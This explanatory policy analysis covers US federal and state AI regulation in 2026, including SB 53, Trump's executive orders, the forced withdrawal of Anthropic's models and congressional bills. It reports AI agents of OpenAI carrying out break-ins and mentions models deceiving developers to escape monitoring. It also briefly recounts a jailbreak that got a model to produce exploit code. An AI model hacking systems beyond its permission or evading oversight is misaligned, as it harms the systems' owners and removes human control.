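California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and must publish a report before releasing a new model of this size. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

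The law protects employees who report dangers, and it requires companies to tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But no official has to approve a model before its release, and the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak plan could comply by publishing it and following it.

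SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to report its agents' break-ins this summer, even though they were serious.

California sued OpenAI over those break-ins anyway. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson does not mention SB 53, and the claim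 about misleading the public sounds like ordinary consumer protection law. If the case rests on older laws like that, repealing every AI law in California would not end it.

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to match California's law more closely. The amended version allows 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a site for companies complying with such laws.

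Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care, regardless of how much computing power went into it. Developers and the businesses using their software had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended harm to a protected group such as women or older people. Businesses also had to assess their systems, tell people when they used one, and let those people appeal decisions. Violations could cost up to $20,000 each.

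The Act never took effect. Colorado's legislature postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reported. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, relies more on notices and explanations to people who lose out, and less on making companies guard against bias in advance.

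### Counting to 10²⁶

Many leading models may fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that.

Whether those models escape the law depends on what Kaplan counted. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and in reinforcement learning a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

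Take an imaginary model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, trained on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

The model is just under the threshold. If its developer then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The law would also apply to a new version that the developer made by training this model further, because the earlier operations still count. But if the developer trained a new model from scratch with better methods and needed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the law would not cover it, even if it was more capable.

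If Kaplan's figure includes every stage of training, which seems the more natural reading, SB 53 does not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the figure leaves out reinforcement learning, the law may cover some of them.

Anthropic is probably covered either way. The law applies to a company once it has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has at least one. Its revenue is also far above $500 million. So it must publish a plan and protect whistleblowers. But the duties to publish a report before release and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release even the best model in the world without a report if that model was below the threshold.

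Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's strictest duties but under none of SB 53's duties for individual models.

Another gap concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability, but SB 53 does not clearly count the operations used to train the larger one. New York's bill, as lawmakers first passed it, explicitly covered some distilled models.

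California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. A lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also many that raise little concern. Legislators could instead define the covered models by what they can do, but a company would then have to test a model before it knew whether the law applied. For now, SB 53 is a weaker safeguard than its supporters wanted, though it also burdens companies less than Trump's complaints about state laws would suggest.

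### What the December 2025 order did

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs agencies to curb the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress passes that framework. It singles out only one of these laws, Colorado's.

| Tool | Deadline | Known result |
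|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; has since backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently missed the deadline |
| Conditions on broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Unclear |
| Communications regulator's disclosure standard | Must start work within 90 days of the Commerce list | Unclear |
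| Trade regulator's policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July 2026 |
| Draft of a federal statute | None | Recommendations in March 2026, but no law |

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Justice Department's AI task force a day before the deadline. Her memo, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. In the task force's two best-documented cases, the department supported suits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already filed.

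xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the department joined the case on 24 April. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused the state of forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. The legal argument was narrower. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the Act exempted AI systems that a business used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued that this exemption let businesses treat people differently by race or sex without the justification that the Constitution demands.

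Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, soon agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI agreed to wait until Weiser had finished writing the detailed rules before making that request. Three weeks after the department joined the case, the legislature replaced the Act. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing, enforcement was still on hold, and Weiser would hold a hearing on rules for the new law on 26 October.

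Colorado's retreat from its AI Act is the closest Trump's order has come to a success, though it happened without a court ruling in the order's favor. The federal suit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the Act in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it before Trump issued his order.

The Minnesota case went worse for xAI. The state has banned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos of people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violates the First Amendment. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused on 4 September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three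 months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

The ruling did not settle whether the ban is constitutional, but the judge found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

Neither case threatens SB 53 or the RAISE Act very much, because those laws have no exemption like Colorado's for diversity and do not restrict what a model may produce. To challenge them, the department would probably have to argue that their reporting requirements compel speech or that the laws burden trade between states. It does not seem to have sued over either law.

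The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, naming the onerous ones and those that the task force should challenge. On 24 April, Axios still wrote that the department had been "due" to publish the list, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Two of the order's other tools depend on the list.

Congress created a fund of about $42 billion in 2021 to extend fast internet to places without it. The Trump administration cut construction costs, which left roughly $20 billion over. The order bars states with onerous AI laws from receiving this leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies must consider giving grants only to states that promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money.

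The phrase about federal law is an important limit, because Congress decides what conditions come with federal money and its broadband law does not mention AI. But a threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it, because a poor state may drop a bill rather than spend two years in court over money it needs now. It is unclear whether any state has lost broadband money over an AI law.

The order directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the order's tools, this is the best suited to preempting SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of reporting duties. It also has one of the weakest legal foundations, because the commission regulates communications such as broadcasting, telephone service and satellites, and would have to persuade a court that Congress had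 also given it power over AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Trump told it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposal on 1 July, nearly four months late. Moriarty (2026) pointed out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that this was just before a holiday weekend. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed aims instead of what users ask for.

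The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives compliance with Colorado's revised law as one reason a company might change an AI system's outputs, and warns that doing so could still be deceptive. For example, a bank might adjust a lending model to reject fewer applicants from one group, while telling customers that the model only predicts who will repay.

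But the FTC also concedes that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being honest about what its model is for. That considerably weakens the case for preemption, because the bank could then obey both Colorado and the FTC. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by making the government a judge of accuracy and that the FTC cannot preempt laws that Congress has not overridden. Even a final version would state how the FTC interprets an existing law, and a judge could disagree.

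Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws, which the order could not do itself. The draft could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions do not bind the task force, so the Justice Department could oppose Minnesota's ban on nudification, a law that protects children as well as adults. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026.

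### The attempts in Congress

Before Trump signed the order, his allies had tried to get Congress to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to broadband funding, an idea Trump later used in his order. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican, moved to strike the ban, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

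Opposition to preemption was less complete than the vote suggests. By then the ban was clearly going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But the vote showed that many Republicans disliked the idea, some because their own states had passed AI laws. Tennessee, for instance, protects singers from AI imitations of their voices.

House Republicans tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption by adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December, and Trump signed his order days later.

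On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next serious attempt, a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as the latest of many AI frameworks in Congress. States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but in return large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and would require audits of the leading companies twice a year.

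The draft would probably have frozen SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate how models are developed. Colorado's law mostly regulates how they are used, so much of it might have survived. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labor unions and consumer groups opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Trahan seems to have moved away from preemption since then. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of the three main frontier AI bills as of early December, including hers, would override stronger state laws.

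The midterm result makes a simple ban on state AI laws very unlikely after January, because Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in both houses. Republicans still have a few weeks to attach a ban to a must-pass bill, but they failed to do this a year ago, when they had more time.

A bargain is more plausible. Many AI companies want one national rulebook, and Democrats could offer it in exchange for stricter federal rules than Obernolte and Trahan proposed. But Trump would have to sign the result, and he may like strict federal rules even less than the state laws they would replace. If the two sides cannot agree, the states will keep passing their own laws, which suits Democrats better than Trump and gives Democrats less reason to hurry.

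### Fifty rulebooks

The best argument for preemption is the cost of complying with different state laws. In his order, Trump criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and says it is hardest on start-ups. A large company can afford lawyers in every state, while a company with ten employees may not be able to afford one. HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* cites the White House's figure of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures.

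The figure counts bills, most of which fail, but 38 states did pass some kind of AI law in 2025, according to AInauten's *Trump Administration Challenges State AI Laws*. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more, although lawmakers had dropped some of their broadest plans in favor of narrower laws on subjects such as chatbots for children. Connecticut has since begun requiring employers to disclose, in the notices they file before mass layoffs, whether AI played a part.

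The cost of the patchwork depends on the kind of law. Illinois has had a law on AI in employment since January 2026, Colorado's is due to take effect next month, and each has its own definitions and notice requirements. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants might have to change its product for each state or stop selling in some of them.

The argument is much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both spare start-ups by applying most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also copied much of California's text, so the makers of frontier models could probably satisfy both laws with one safety plan.

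Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to write a national standard but has not. If it blocked state laws before writing one, there might be no rules at all. They also point out that companies already cope with differences between states. All 50 states have their own laws requiring companies to tell customers when their data is stolen, and Congress has never replaced them with a national law. Companies have complained about these differences for two decades, but few have stopped collecting data because of them.

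A harder objection for the states to answer is that one state can end up governing the others, much as European rules affect Americans. California's requirements for a model will shape what people in Texas use, even though Texans can't vote in California. But SB 53 mainly requires paperwork, which hardly affects what Texans get, and Congress can intervene whenever enough of its members object. The objection would be much stronger against a law that told companies how to train their models.

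Frontier models are the same in every state, which is a good argument for regulating them with a single national law. But the argument for blocking state laws before such a law exists is weak, and Congress has so far not accepted it.

### The "AI Hoax" posts

Trump's most heated attack on AI regulation came two months before Shenzhen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman made similar appeals. Trump responded two days later with six posts on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said it was a hoax "that AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. His post accusing Democrats of an "AI Hoax",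 which Adams recalled in November, appears to be from the same series.

In one of the posts, quoted in Stan (2026), *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Presumably they never have, but Trump was assuming that the regulation would ruin the AI companies. Companies have often asked for rules they expected to survive. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its smaller rivals suspected that it wanted to protect its lead. Someone could suspect the AI companies of the same motive, but then the rules would be good for them, contrary to Trump's claim.

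The quoted posts are about fears of AI and regulation in general, and none mentions state laws. No news report seems to have tied Trump's Shenzhen remarks to state laws, and Adams never mentions those laws. Any link is an inference from Trump's record at home and his loose wording.

The inference is reasonable as a guide to his views. His December 2025 order says that excessive state regulation "thwarts" American companies and threatens to "stymie innovation", which is close to what he told the leaders in Shenzhen. But if his promise that "we won't allow that to happen" did cover the states, he was already failing to keep it, because SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months when he spoke.

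## Federal control over the release of advanced models

The Trump administration has twice used the power to stop a company from releasing an AI model, a power that California's SB 53 gives to no official. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Both interventions came within a month of an executive order in which Trump promised that federal checks on new models would be voluntary.

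### The June 2026 order

Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Trump settled on giving the government up to 30 days with each model. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

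In the order's opening lines, he wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", using the same verb as in Shenzhen. The checks on new models work roughly like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and choose a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.
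3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as banks and utilities can use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers get it.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to partners, although many reports described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also includes no procedure for handling a model that worries the testers. Nobody has to approve the release, and developers face no penalty for ignoring the process.

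The tests measure only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. However, because the NSA judges a model by what it can do, the order can cover efficient models that fall below California's threshold for computing power.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight (Daily, Halse et al., 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Just Security, a legal site, argued that Trump would have needed a new or existing law to require permits lawfully, and the order cites none.

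But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and the White House text elsewhere preserves federal agencies' existing powers. These include the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

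Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export wherever it happens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off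 both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that he gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

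The letter relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An older type of regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license because its product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence.

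Neither obviously applies. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, whereas Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Japanese. He could argue that a user in Canada might pass on access to someone in China, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

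An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the Commerce Department could have put the models on its regular list of controlled items instead. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the department rescinded it under Trump in May 2025.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, the courts may never decide whether he had the authority to impose them.

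Anthropic also disputed the facts. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the demonstration attack. If that is right, Chinese intelligence officers could have done everything in Amazon's report with a Chinese model, and the government had as much reason to restrict GPT-5.5 as Fable.

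Only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government therefore had a better argument than the one based on Amazon's examples, because even a harmless jailbreak shows that someone has got past a safeguard, and a more dangerous jailbreak might follow. Anthropic thinks people will probably find a more dangerous one eventually. But the same is true of every company's safeguards, and if that were reason enough to withdraw Fable, most other advanced models would have to be withdrawn too. Anthropic warned that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

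On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos to return for a list of approved organizations. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks.

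By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had reported. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. This makes the original emergency look less serious, but Anthropic, which built the old safeguards, is the only public source for CAISI's favorable view of them.

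Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the testing. Like the June order, these promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was deciding whether the company's best products could go back on sale.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, citing security, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

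OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 companies got access, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's announcement more gently described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news".

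CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The administration then cleared a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The restrictions had lasted 13 days.

No public document gives a legal basis for the request, though a request does not need one. OpenAI could have refused, but Lutnick had just taken its rival's best models off the market with a single letter, and he could have sent OpenAI the same letter.

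### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process in detail. They finished on time, discussed the result with selected companies on 4 August, and decided not to publish it.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports leaked details from people who had heard officials describe the framework. They said it covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

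The framework excludes open models, for which a check before release matters most because a government cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies. But the best open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American process was unlikely to attract their developers. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a source said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces" and that China does not care about that.

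Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) wrote for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The government agreed that month to look for a narrower set of documents but released none of them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had contacted OpenAI, replied that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and that all of them were exempt from disclosure. It argued that releasing them could cause "grave damage to national security", and also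 cited business secrets and the confidentiality of advice to the president.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of the withheld records. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government tells AI companies which partners it has cleared to use a model before its release. The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing customers more than two months after GPT-5.6 came out. The government listed only one record on the program's legal authority, a draft executive order from May.

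Secrecy is fairly easy to justify for the hacking tests, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA. It is much harder to justify for the rest of the framework. A developer could know what counts as a covered model without seeing any classified questions, just as car makers know what a crash test requires. Semafor offered a milder explanation, that the government isn't hiding much because it has not yet worked out how to evaluate these models. The framework is seven pages long and its definitions are vague, which is consistent with that explanation.

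### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, who works at a liberal think tank, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He asked which models the secret framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies that take part may still share their models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

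Conner had made the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the government now does a licensing agency's main jobs: it sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells the company when the public may have it. The action against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused.

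Conner worries most about abuse. A president could name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or delay a company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own. Because the lists are secret, voters might never find out. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

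Some critics on the right agree with him. In *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation said that the June order's testing program had become involuntary licensing, as the writer had predicted when Trump signed it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without an agreed threshold.

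Officials have defended themselves mainly on procedural grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the action against Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the June order only formalized what companies already did. OpenAI, for instance, had its own program for giving trusted defenders early access to models.

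This is a fair description of the June order but not of what followed. Anthropic could not choose to end the delay, as a company can when it delays its own release.

Some of the administration's critics suspect that it wanted to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon had been fighting the company in court for months over the military's use of its models. But the government also held back OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, and Lutnick lifted the controls fairly quickly. The dispute with Anthropic may still have made officials less willing to call the company before sending the letter.

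The phrase "de facto licensing" was accurate in June and early July. For 18 days Anthropic needed a license to serve foreigners, and OpenAI waited for clearance that it had no legal duty to obtain. It is less clear how well the phrase describes the system since August. Officials may be turning down models or demanding changes, or they may just be reading test results without intervening.

### The bills in Congress

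Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. By 4 December its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web described the bill in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026).

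| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what showing | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The federal government | That the model is dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The federal government, by withholding approval | None needed before release, because the developer must first get approval | Stronger state laws survive |
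| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The federal government | That the model is dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that would openly create a license. Under the other three, a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. The difference matters most when testers cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. An approval system would keep that model off the market, while Anthropic's bill would let the developer release it.

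The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in other respects. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways, and allow the government to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time in AI, and it has just one Republican backer.

Anthropic's bill would probably have prevented what happened to the company, because Lutnick could hardly have persuaded a judge that a jailbreak yielding routine bug reports was an imminent catastrophe. In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress, and it would not have required evaluators to hold a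 license. Its biggest weakness is the requirement that the danger be imminent, because a model's danger often depends on who uses it after release, which no one can prove in advance. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Under any of these proposals, the Commerce Department could keep sending letters like Lutnick's unless Congress also amended the export control laws. A company would struggle to challenge such a letter in court, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute people normally use to sue federal agencies.

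### Trump's "bad elements"

The administration's handling of frontier models fits Trump's admission in Shenzhen that AI has bad elements to manage. Officials cited the dangers of hacking and foreign military intelligence, restricted three models, and lifted the restrictions within weeks. This is also consistent with his use of "globalist" as a criticism, since no foreign government or international body took part.

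Lutnick's letter does not fit Trump's promise to block "anything to control or stifle SI", if the promise covers what Americans do at home. The letter controlled AI more directly than any state law Trump has attacked. SB 53 requires a company like Anthropic to publish a safety plan, whereas Lutnick took away a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Trump's defenders might answer that only standing rules count as regulation, so an emergency measure doesn't. But a company that has to switch off its best model would probably prefer a standing rule, because it could read the rule in advance.

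In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy", made case by case by an administration that says AI should not be regulated. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, a more favorable description of the same policy. He seems to object less to government control of AI than to rules that would also bind the government, such as published thresholds, deadlines and appeals.

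For almost three weeks in June, the US government barred citizens of every other APEC member from using Fable.

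## Limits on China's access to AI chips

On 19 November, the day Trump promised the APEC leaders not to allow anything that would "control or stifle SI", a US rule took effect that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Data centers anywhere in the world now need an American license to supply these companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. By early December, leaders in Congress were preparing to add stricter limits on chip sales to the annual defense bill.

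### How renting avoided the earlier controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the restrictions also apply to Chinese companies abroad. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they need a license to supply such chips to any company headquartered in China. For example, an exporter would need a license to ship advanced Nvidia chips to a data center that Alibaba owns in Malaysia.

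But a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in another company's data center outside China, train a model on them over the internet and download the result. BIS had long treated this as outside the export rules, like letting foreigners use software online, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

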